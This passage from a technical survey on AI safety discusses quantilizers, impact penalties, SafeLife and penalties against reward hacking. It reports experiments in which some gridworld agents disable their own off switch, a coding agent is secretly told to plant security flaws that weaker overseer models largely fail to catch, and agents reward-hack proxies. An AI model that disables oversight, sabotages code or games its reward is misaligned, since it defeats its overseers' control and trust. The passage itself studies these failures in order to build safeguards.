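Every bound so far depends on small differences at each step. Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, instead limited how much more likely any complete plan can become. The designer starts with a trusted distribution over plans, such as the distribution of plans that human operators would follow. A *quantilizer* ranks the plans by estimated score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to the original probabilities.

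No plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. For any cost $c$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{trusted}}[c].$$

The designer doesn't need to know what the cost is, because the inequality holds simultaneously for the flooded road, a ruined crop and harms nobody has thought of. Taylor also proved that among all ways of choosing a plan that keep every such cost within a factor of $1/q$, the quantilizer has the highest expected score.

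In the irrigation example, about 1% of the operators' 100-step plans lead to a flood. With $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer's risk of causing a flood is at most 10%, and calculating this bound doesn't require a measure of impact. The risk may well reach 10%, because the flooding plans make up a tenth of the top 10% if they have the highest scores. In that case, the controller would flood the road every time at $q = 0.01$.

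Quantilizing over whole plans bounds the risk more tightly than quantilizing separately at every step. A controller that quantilizes at every step, again with $q = 0.1$, can make each action ten times as likely. For the gate this is not much worse, because a single rare action is enough to cause the flood, and the risk over 100 steps is about 9.5%. But a harm that takes three rare actions in a row could become a thousand times as likely, and the general bound on the increase over 100 steps is a factor of $10^{100}$.

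The drawback is that a quantilizer can only do what the operators might have done. If they would follow the best irrigation plan only once in a million episodes, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ will pick it at most once in 100,000. The guarantee also depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If a tired operator floods the road in one episode out of five, the bound on the probability of flooding at $q = 0.1$ is 200%, which guarantees nothing.

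## The case for penalizing changes to the world

An impact penalty reduces the agent's reward based on how much its actions change the world. The agent may still take any action, even if nobody has demonstrated it and the operators would not have chosen it.

Penalizing changes to the world should help keep a learner on-distribution. A model learned from a log describes the world as it was when the operators recorded the log. The model becomes less accurate if the world changes, or if the agent brings about conditions that were rare at the time. An agent that leaves the world much as it found it causes neither, so its model should stay about as accurate as it was at the start.

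Suppose no operator ever set the valve to 40% open, but this setting would keep the soil moisture unusually steady. For a controller that uses it, the KL divergence from the operators' policy is infinite, and a quantilizer would never pick it. An impact penalty would be very small, since the field stays at an ordinary moisture level and the road stays dry. The log has no data on the 40% setting, so the controller needs another way to predict its effect, such as a formula for the flow through a valve.

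### The argument as a bound

The simulation lemma makes this more precise. Let $d(s)$ be the distance of state $s$ from the baseline, on a scale from 0 to 1, and assume that the model's L1 error in state $s$ is at most $\epsilon_0 + K d(s)$, whatever the action. Then

$$\left|V_\pi(P) - V_\pi(\hat P)\right| \le \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\epsilon_0 + K\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_\pi}[d(s)]\right).$$

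The expectation on the right is the policy's average impact. An agent that keeps this average low also keeps its predictions accurate, however strange its actions are.

In this example, the discount factor is 0.9, rewards are at most 1, $\epsilon_0 = 0.01$, $K = 2$, and $d$ is 1 when the road is flooded and 0 otherwise. If the controller uses the 40% setting at every step and never floods the road, the new bound is 0.45, out of a maximum return of 10. The MBPO bound, which grows with policy shift instead, is about 400 for the same controller because its actions don't overlap with the operators'. If the controller opens the gate on the first step, the new bound is about 81, which is as useless as the original lemma was in that case.

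The assumption does most of the work here, and a model can violate it, for instance by being wrong about the 40% setting itself.

### Who comes close to making this argument

The bound above is a reconstruction, because the papers that developed impact penalties don't seem to argue that low impact keeps a transition kernel valid. Researchers proposed these penalties mainly to prevent side effects, meaning harm that the reward function omits. Several of the papers make a similar argument about the reward, however.

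The closest argument is in a footnote to *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017). The footnote describes an AI that gives stock-market advice, whose owners will announce that the advice was good if they are ten times richer a year later. The announcement is only loosely connected to what the owners want, and telling a powerful AI to bring it about would be dangerous. But in a world without the AI, the announcement is a safe measure of success. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that it stays safe because "we are extending that world via low impact to situations where the AI exists".

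If we replace the announcement with the moisture sensors, we get the reward condition, which a low-impact controller meets by keeping the road dry.

In their review *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) apply similar reasoning to the impact measure itself. Once the agent stays in the low-impact region, the measure has to be accurate only there, and elsewhere just good enough to steer the agent back. They add that overestimating impact is fairly harmless because it only makes the agent less useful.

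Others compare impact penalties with regularization, which stops a statistical model from fitting its training data too closely. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early statement of attainable utility preservation, says that with such a penalty "we avoid overfitting the environment to an incomplete utility function". Another post, *four ways an impact measure could help alignment*, suggests that an AI should not optimize the world heavily until it has much evidence that its utility function is right. It also suggests that designers could phase out the penalty as this evidence accumulates.

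All of these concern an unreliable reward. It is natural to extend them to an unreliable transition kernel, but the support for doing so comes from the simulation lemma and the assumption about model error, not from the literature on impact penalties.

### The first formal proposal

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to make a powerful AI safe without listing everything it must not do. The web page *low impact* explains that such a list is very hard to write, while "have fewer side effects" might have a simple core that an agent could learn with a manageable amount of training.

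Armstrong and Levinstein give the AI a utility function of the form

$$U = u - \lambda R,$$

where $u$ rewards the task, $R$ measures impact and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They put an upper limit on $u$ but none on $R$, so that success at the task can never make up for an enormous impact.

Their baseline is the world in which nobody switched the AI on. To give this event a definite probability, they imagine that the "on" signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI compares the future given that the signal arrived with the future given that it didn't.

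At the level of atoms, every action changes everything. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world by a huge number of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their versions of $R$ is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values $v$:

$$R = \max_v \left|P(v \mid \text{on}) - P(v \mid \text{off})\right|.$$

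Suppose the only variable is whether the road is flooded, and that it never floods without the controller. If the controller opens the gate with probability 0.01 at each step, the road floods within 100 steps with probability 0.63, so $R = 0.63$. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that with millions of variables, an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. KL divergence won't work as the measure because the event "the AI is on" has probability 1 in one distribution and 0 in the other, so the divergence would always be infinite.

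The strength $\lambda$ is harder to choose than the measure. Designers could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI becomes useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that one small reduction could take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. In some cases there may be no safe value in between, because any visible action has large consequences.

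### Choosing a baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated two choices that earlier proposals had combined. One is the baseline state $s'_t$ and the other is the deviation measure $d$, which says how far the current state is from the baseline. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

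The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works if nothing but the agent changes the world. Otherwise the penalty also covers changes the agent didn't cause, which gives the agent a reason to prevent them. An irrigation controller with this baseline would reduce its penalty by stopping the farmer from harvesting the crop. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior *interference*.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. This baseline removes the incentive to interfere but creates an incentive for *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes the effects of its own actions. Suppose the river is about to flood the road and the controller earns a reward for diverting the water. The road is under water in the baseline, so the controller is penalized at every later step for keeping it dry. After collecting its reward, the controller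 can end the penalty by flooding the road itself.

The *stepwise* inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is penalized for each change once, at the time it acts, so it gains nothing by undoing the change later. To catch delayed effects, the method simulates doing nothing from both the current state and the baseline state and compares the two futures. Krakovna and colleagues call these simulations *inaction rollouts*.

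Doing nothing isn't always safe or normal. A car on a winding road, they point out, will crash if the driver does nothing, so a penalty measured against that outcome would ignore coffee spilled in the car. A better baseline would be following the road. For a controller that wants to keep its model valid, the natural baseline would be the operators' policy, since the log shows the field as they managed it, not as it would be if nobody watered it.

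### Choosing a deviation measure

An obvious deviation measure is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Let $N_\pi(x;y)$ be the number of steps policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of $y$ from $x$ as

$$\mathrm{Reach}(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

which is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and in between otherwise. *Unreachability* is $1 - \mathrm{Reach}(s_t; s'_t)$. It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking another ninety-nine.

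*Relative reachability* fixes this by averaging the loss of reachability over all states:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y}\left[\mathrm{Reach}(s'_t;y) - \mathrm{Reach}(s_t;y)\right]_+,$$

where the sum runs over all $n$ states and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces a negative number with 0.

The stepwise version replaces each reachability with its average along the inaction rollout,

$$\overline{\mathrm{Reach}}(x;y) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\mathrm{Reach}(x_k;y),$$

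where $x_k$ is the state after $k$ steps of doing nothing from $x$. According to *Impact Regularization*, the hope is that an agent that can still reach many states can still reach the right one.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) looks at goals instead of states. The designer picks $m$ auxiliary reward functions, which need not include the true one, and the agent pays for changing how well it could do at each. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use the form

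$$r(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|G_i(a) - G_i(\text{nothing})\right|,$$

where $G_i(a)$ is the highest return the agent could get on the $i$-th auxiliary reward if it took action $a$ in the current state, and $G_i(\text{nothing})$ is the highest it could get if it did nothing for that step. The absolute value means that the agent also pays for gaining abilities. This is deliberate, because an agent that becomes better at achieving almost any goal has gained power.

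### What the sluice gate costs

Suppose the farm has only three states: dry field, moist field and flooded road. Opening the valve makes the field moist for one step, doing nothing lets it dry out, and opening the gate floods the road permanently. The field starts dry, and both discount factors are 0.9.

Relative reachability compares the flooded state with the dry state that would have resulted from doing nothing. From the dry state, the reachability of the dry, moist and flooded states is 1, 0.9 and 0.9. From the flooded state, the values are 0, 0 and 1. Only decreases count, so the penalty for opening the gate is $(1 + 0.9)/3 = 0.63$. The rollouts don't change this penalty, because both states stay the same if the controller does nothing.

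Opening the valve incurs a much smaller penalty. The moist field puts the dry state one step further away, a loss of 0.1. But the field dries out by itself at the next step, so this loss has a weight of only 0.1 in the rollout. The penalty is $0.1 \times 0.1/3 = 0.0033$.

Suppose AUP uses one auxiliary reward per state, which gives 1 for every step the controller spends there. After doing nothing, the controller can get returns of 10, 8.1 and 8.1 on the rewards for dry, moist and flooded. After opening the gate, it can get 1, 0 and 9. These returns differ from those for doing nothing by $(9 + 8.1 + 0.9)/3 = 6$ on average, so the penalty is $6\lambda$. After opening the valve, it can get 9.1, 9 and 8.1, so the penalty is $0.6\lambda$.

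A controller has to open the valve at every step to keep the field moist, so the table also gives the discounted total for doing that. The last row applies inaction rollouts to AUP, as Krakovna and colleagues do in their stepwise version. All figures use $\lambda = 1$.

| Deviation measure | Open gate once | Open valve once | Open valve at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise relative reachability | 0.63 | 0.0033 | 0.033 |
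| AUP without rollouts | 6.0 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| AUP with rollouts | 6.7 | 0.067 | 0.67 |

As before, the flood has a measured return of 10 and ordinary irrigation has 8. With relative reachability, irrigation is the better choice when $\lambda$ is above about 3.3. At $\lambda = 4$, the return after the penalty is 7.9 for irrigation and 7.5 for the flood.

AUP without rollouts fails in this example. The flood and the irrigation incur the same total penalty, so the flood stays ahead by 2 at every value of $\lambda$, and the controller chooses it unless the penalty is so large that it does nothing. The controller is penalized only once for the permanent flood but again for every watering, even though each watering wears off within a step. Rollouts correct this by giving little weight to changes that would fade if the controller stopped, and any $\lambda$ above about 0.33 then prevents the flood.

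Turner and colleagues prove a more general result about reversible changes. Suppose an agent can be sure of getting from either of two states to the other within $k$ steps. Then for any reward function between 0 and 1, the best achievable returns from the two states differ by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

The bound holds because, in the worst case, the agent gets no reward for the $k$ steps it takes to return, and then continues as if it had never left. With a discount factor of 0.9, a change that the agent can undo in one step reduces its return by at most 1 out of a possible 10, and a change that takes five steps to undo reduces it by at most 4.1. The bound doesn't cover the flood, because the agent can't undo it.

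This result is probably the best theoretical argument for penalizing irreversible change, because it applies to every reward function. The farm's owners don't have to know what the reward leaves out. If the controller has made only reversible changes, they can correct the reward later without having lost much.

### Gridworld tests of the design choices

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in small grids, each built to expose one bad incentive. In the Sushi grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, and taking the dish off the belt doesn't change how fast the agent can reach its goal. In the Vase grid, the agent earns 50 points for saving a vase from the end of a belt, and an agent that offsets its effects puts the vase back afterwards. In the Box grid, an agent taking the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner and can't get it out, while a slightly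 longer route leaves the box movable.

A tabular Q-learning agent trained for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline and deviation measure. $\lambda$ was tuned separately for each combination, and the results were averaged over 20 random seeds. The agent had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. The table shows results for discounted relative reachability.

| Grid | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
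|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi (interference) | failed | passed | passed |
| Vase (offsetting) | passed | failed | passed |
| Box (size of the damage) | passed | passed | passed |

Agents with the unreachability penalty failed the Box grid under every baseline, and so did an agent with no penalty. But the agent with no penalty did well on the other two grids, scoring 0.8 and 0.98 out of 1. Badly designed penalties caused the interference and the offsetting, so adding a penalty can make an agent worse.

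In another grid, the agent could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losing abilities disabled it, while those penalized for any change in their abilities did not. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains as well makes it harder for the agent to bring about changes people want.

These grids are now mainly of historical interest. The exact method computes how reachable each state is from every other state, which is impossible in a large environment.

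### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provided a harder test. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells come alive or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. The agent walks through the grid and can create or destroy cells. A small disturbance can spread unpredictably, and there are billions of possible states. The paper concluded that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in environments of that size.

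Turner and colleagues scaled AUP to four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned rewards for building gray cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. The reward ignored green cells, so the researchers measured side effects as damage to green patterns, comparing the green cells at the end of each episode with the pattern that would have developed without the agent.

Turner and colleagues couldn't use one auxiliary reward per state because there were billions of states. Instead, the agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could earn, and a further 3.9 million learning the real task with the AUP penalty, while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. For comparison, they trained an agent with the same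 learning algorithm, PPO, and no penalty. They generally used four sets of eight random environments per task and five random seeds per set.

| Task | Reward relative to no penalty | Side effects relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build cells, easy version | somewhat higher | 28% |
| Remove cells | about the same | about 75% |
| Build cells, more green patterns | lower | 63% |
| Build cells, random spawners | 111% | 39% |

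The AUP agent did less damage on every task and earned less reward on only one. The size of the improvement is less certain, because in a separate set of runs on the easy task, the same default settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%.

A simpler penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state prevented more damage than AUP on two of the three tasks where nothing moved by itself, but it always reduced reward. On the task with random spawners, it failed because of the same weakness the starting-state baseline had in much smaller worlds, and the agent wandered about and usually got no reward.

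One auxiliary reward worked better than four or eight, which is puzzling because earlier experiments in small grids had needed about five. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern reduces the achievable return for most goals, so one goal can represent many. They also suggest that the penalty may have sped up learning by giving the agent extra guidance, which would explain how a penalized agent could earn more reward than an unpenalized one. When $\lambda$ rose much above 0.5, the agent stopped moving.

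SafeLife is weak evidence for the on-distribution argument. The main comparison tested agents in the environments they had trained in, and none of the agents planned with a learned model, so the experiment couldn't show whether low impact keeps a model accurate. In further tests, side effects tended to increase with the number of training environments, although one version of AUP still reduced them without losing reward when every episode used a new environment.

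### Later penalties

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes rewarding the agent for staying able to reach states that future tasks might require. Naiff and Goel describe the paper's penalty as a variant of relative reachability, equivalent to it in environments without randomness.

*All's Well That Ends Well* proposes a penalty that depends only on the agent's final impact. In Naiff and Goel's notation, the penalty at each step is $\gamma d_{t+1} - d_t$, where $d_t$ is the agent's current distance from the baseline. In the discounted sum over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate distances cancel, so an agent that starts at the baseline receives a total penalty of $\gamma^T d_T$. The agent can therefore open a door and close it again with no total penalty. The method can also work with standard learning algorithms that have no model of the environment. But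 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 steps, $\gamma^T$ is about 0.00003, so the irrigation controller would receive almost no penalty for flooding the road. The penalty suits tasks in which the end of the episode still has substantial weight.

### Calibrating the penalty during deployment

None of this solves Armstrong and Levinstein's problem of choosing $\lambda$. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it while the agent is running. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), starts with a generalized AUP penalty:

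$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\right|.$$

Here $a_0$ is a cautious baseline action, and each $q_i$ is a score from an overseer, which can be any function that rates actions. If the scores are optimal returns on auxiliary rewards, the penalty is AUP. If they are ratings from small language models, the penalty applies when the overseers rate an action differently from the baseline action, whether or not the action changes much in the world.

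At each step the agent takes the action with the highest value of $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is its own estimate of how useful the action is. It then observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

The designer chooses the target rate $\alpha$ and the step size $\eta$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.095 and every safe step lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen safe steps therefore cancel one violation, which is a violation rate of one in 20.

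Overman and Bayati prove that for any sequence of states, the average loss over the first $n$ steps is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the initial weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight at which the agent always takes the baseline action. Such a weight exists if there are finitely many states and actions and every other action has a positive penalty. The proof also assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss. Whenever $\lambda_t$ reaches $\bar\lambda$, the next loss is then zero and the weight falls, so it can never exceed $\bar\lambda + \eta$. Adding up the updates shows that the total loss above target equals the total change in $\lambda$ divided by $\eta$, and the bound follows.

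If $\lambda_0 = 0$ and $\bar\lambda = 2$, the settings above guarantee a violation rate of at most 26% after 100 steps and 5.2% after 10,000. The guarantee doesn't require the coverage condition or the model condition, and it holds even if an adversary picks the states. It does require someone to observe the losses during deployment, though Overman and Bayati show that a limited delay or random errors in the observations weaken the bound only gradually.

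The guarantee limits the rate of violations but doesn't rule out any particular one. If opening the gate counts as a violation, a target of 5% allows five openings in 100 steps, and the first one permanently floods the road. If every step with a flooded road counts instead, even doing nothing causes a loss after a flood, and the theorem no longer applies. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that CCO is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

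The test of CCO used 300 real programming problems from SWE-bench Lite. For each problem, a coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. About half the time, the agent had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The quickest patch was the baseline. Ten overseers based on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each patch, and each overseer saw only the patch, the problem and four random files. The first and last rows of the table show the results of always taking the quickest patch and always taking the most thorough one.

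| Target rate of flawed patches | Actual rate | Problems solved | Solved by a random mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always quickest | 0% | 12.0% | – |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

CCO came close to its targets or stayed below them, as the theorem predicts. The last column, calculated from the two extremes, gives the expected number of problems solved by a system that ignores the overseers and picks at random between the quickest and the most thorough patch, with the odds set to match CCO's actual rate of flawed patches. CCO solved between one and four more problems out of 300 than this mixture. So CCO does control the violation rate, but there is little sign that the overseers could tell good patches from bad ones.

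The results were better on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures with labels for unethical acts. In one game, with a target violation rate of 10%, CCO cut violations from 21.5% to 10.9% of steps. It scored 49.0, compared with 54.0 for an agent without a penalty and 35.0 for one that always chose the least harmful action. In a second game with the same target, violations fell from 30.0% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its unconstrained score.

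In the programming test, Overman and Bayati also raised the probability of a secret instruction from 0.2 to 0.8 after 100 problems, then lowered it back to 0.2 after 200. With a target of 5%, CCO's rates in the three phases were 6.7%, 6.1% and 3.8%. A method that adjusted the threshold for a majority vote among the same overseers let through 18.2% in the middle phase.

The last experiment compared CCO with ordinary AUP at a fixed weight of 0.2, in a grid where wildlife is dense in summer and sparse in winter. In summer, CCO did less harm than AUP (61 against 88) and also waited less. In winter, it did more harm (55 against 19) but visited 36 cells, compared with AUP's 19. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off, because harm was less serious in winter and the fixed penalty made the agent stand still for up to 33 steps at a time.

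## Whether similar actions keep the agent in similar states

A policy-divergence penalty compares action probabilities, but the coverage and reward conditions depend on which states the agent visits. The penalty therefore preserves these conditions only if similar actions lead to similar states.

With the sluice gate, they don't. The operators open the gate with probability 0.0001 per step and the learned controller with probability 0.01, so the total variation between the policies is about 0.01 at each step. Anyone who watched a single step would have almost no chance of telling them apart. Over 100 steps, though, the probabilities of a flood are

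$$1-(1-0.0001)^{100}\approx 0.01 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-(1-0.01)^{100}\approx 0.63.$$

The difference accumulates because the flood is permanent. If the road drained by the next step, it would be under water for only about 1% of the controller's steps.

### Closeness over a whole episode

While the gate is still closed, the KL divergence between the policies is 0.036 nats per step (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). To compare whole episodes, we write the probability of an episode as a product:

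$$p_\pi(\text{episode}) = p_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t).$$

If both policies act in the same environment, $p_0$ and $P$ cancel when we take the ratio, and only the action probabilities remain. The divergence between episodes is therefore the expected sum of the divergences at each step:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

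Suppose the two policies behave identically once the gate is open. The learned controller spends an average of 63.4 steps with the gate closed, so the total divergence is $63.4 \times 0.0362 \approx 2.3$ nats.

The *data processing inequality* connects this total to the states. For anything we can compute from an episode, such as its final state or whether the road flooded, the two policies' distributions of that result are no further apart in KL divergence than their distributions of whole episodes. The divergence between a 63% and a 1% chance of flooding is 2.27 nats, just under the limit of 2.30, so almost all of the difference between these policies shows up as floods.

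A designer can also use the inequality in reverse, to bound the risk of a flood by limiting divergence. A limit of 0.037 nats over the whole episode keeps that risk to at most about 4.7%. The learned controller meets a limit of 0.037 nats per step, yet it floods the road in 63% of episodes.

The same argument covers discounted occupancy. Stop an episode at a random step, choosing step $t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, and record the state and action. They follow the occupancy measure, so

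$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) \le \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

The right-hand side is 0.33 for the gate. The controller's occupancy of flooded states is 0.083 and the operators' is 0.0009, which gives a divergence of 0.29.

Closeness over the whole episode is enough to keep the states similar, but it is often much stricter than necessary. If the field has two identical valves, the operators might use the left one 99% of the time while the controller uses the right one 99% of the time. The divergence would be 4.5 nats per step and 450 over the episode, but the moisture would be the same. A designer who relies on a whole-episode limit to prevent the flood would have to forbid this harmless change too.

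### Compounding errors in imitation

In imitation learning, an agent copies an expert's recorded actions. *Behavior cloning*, the simplest method, treats this as an ordinary prediction problem: given a state, predict the expert's action. If the agent makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon = 0.01$ at each of 100 steps and never recovers, it loses 37 steps' worth of reward on average. If each mistake lost only the reward for its own step, the average loss would be one step's worth.

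*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses this argument to explain a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved in 2010. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, the loss over $H$ steps is at most of the order of

$$\min\{H,\ \epsilon H^2\}.$$

The square appears because there are $H$ chances to make the first mistake, and each can cost up to $H$ steps.

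One remedy is DAgger, which lets the learner ask the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches. According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, this cannot improve on behavior cloning in the worst case, because expert advice helps little after an irreversible mistake. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reviews a more favorable result for problems in which mistakes are recoverable. If a single mistake lowers the return by at most $\mu$, DAgger replaces the factor $H^2$ with $\mu H$. With the gate, $\mu$ can be almost the length of the episode. A penalty on irreversible changes would keep $\mu$ small and so directly address the cause of the accumulation, whereas an action penalty only reduces $\epsilon$.

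Errors can grow even faster if actions are continuous, such as setting the angle of a valve. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the loss can grow exponentially with the horizon when the system is unstable without active correction. This can happen however easy the underlying prediction problem is, and even infinitely long demonstrations don't help.

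There is some disagreement about how much of the problem seen in practice comes from the horizon. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) points out that the many experiments in which DAgger-like methods beat cloning typically did not isolate the effect of the loss function. The loss matters because a logarithmic loss sums $-\ln\pi(a \mid s)$ over a whole demonstration, so minimizing it brings the learner's distribution over whole episodes closer to the demonstrator's in KL divergence, although this KL divergence is taken in the opposite direction to the one in the penalty above.

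### Penalizing occupancy instead

If the worry is about states, the designer can penalize a change in the states themselves. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a bound for this kind of occupancy penalty that holds even though nobody can observe the true reward. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the reference policy's states and actions, and let $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ be their standard deviations there. If a new policy changes the average proxy reward per step by $\tilde\Delta$, the change $\Delta$ in the true one satisfies

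$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\tilde\Delta}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}\right).$$

To see why, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and call them $\tilde Z$ and $Z$. The part of the proxy uncorrelated with the true reward, $\tilde Z - \rho Z$, has variance $1-\rho^2$. Its average under the new policy equals its covariance with the ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$ under the reference policy. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, and the variance of the ratio is the chi-squared divergence. The bound therefore requires the new policy to stay within the reference policy's support.

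We can check the bound using the gate example. Suppose the reward has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 while the road is dry, under both policies. As before, a flood changes the measured reward to 1 and the intended reward to 0. The correlation between the two rewards under the operators' policy is then 0.957, which is high because floods are rare. The learned controller raises the measured reward by 0.016 per step. The chi-squared divergence between the state occupancies is 7.4, so by the bound, the intended reward falls by at most 0.068 per step. The actual fall is 0.065.

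The bound suggests maximizing

$$\tilde\Delta - \tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}.$$

For the learned controller, the penalty is 0.079 and the gain is 0.016, so it scores lower than the operators' policy. Any policy with a positive score is guaranteed to improve the true reward, but such a policy may not exist. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which no policy gets a positive score, even though a better policy exists inside the support and has a higher proxy reward.

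### Why an action penalty cannot do the same

A KL penalty on actions with a weight above about 0.5 would also reject the learned controller. But the designer can't calculate that weight from the correlation, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no formula for doing so could work in every environment. Their theorem covers any penalty that averages a divergence between action distributions over time and then applies an increasing function to the average. The divergence can be KL, chi-squared or any other *f-divergence*, a measure built from the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities. For every such penalty and every correlation below 1, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalized objective but lowers the true reward.

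The environment has four states. Two of them are there only to produce the required correlation. The agent can move permanently from the third to the fourth, which changes the true reward from 1 to −1 and the proxy from −1 to 1. The reference policy makes this move with probability $1-\gamma$ per step, and the new policy is twice as likely to make it. The table gives the results for a correlation of 0.5.

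| | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of leaving, reference and new | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.001 and 0.002 |
| Gain in proxy reward per step | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Loss of true reward per step | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Average KL divergence between actions | 0.00033 | 0.000032 |
| KL weight needed to cancel the gain | 250 | 2,600 |
| Occupancy penalty at the recommended weight | 0.144 | 0.144 |

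As the horizon gets longer, the harm stays the same but the action penalty shrinks toward zero. For any weight the designer chooses, a long enough horizon makes the action penalty too small to prevent the harm. The occupancy penalty doesn't change, and it exceeds the gain in both cases.

The theorem depends on dividing the summed discounted divergences by the horizon. Without that division, the sums are about 0.033 and 0.032. An action penalty can therefore limit the change in states if its weight grows in proportion to the horizon, but it would then also be strong enough to stop the controller from switching between two identical valves.

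### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two kinds of penalty in five environments where optimizing the proxy reward alone leads to reward hacking. In glucose control, the agent gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, and the proxy gives more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. In the pandemic simulator, the agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political consequences. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, and when it stands at the sprinkler, every tomato looks watered. For the chatbot, a small reward model served as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward.

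The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds for the best version of each kind of penalty at its best weight. Higher is better.

| Environment | No penalty | Reference policy | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
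| Glucose (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.94 | equivalent | – |

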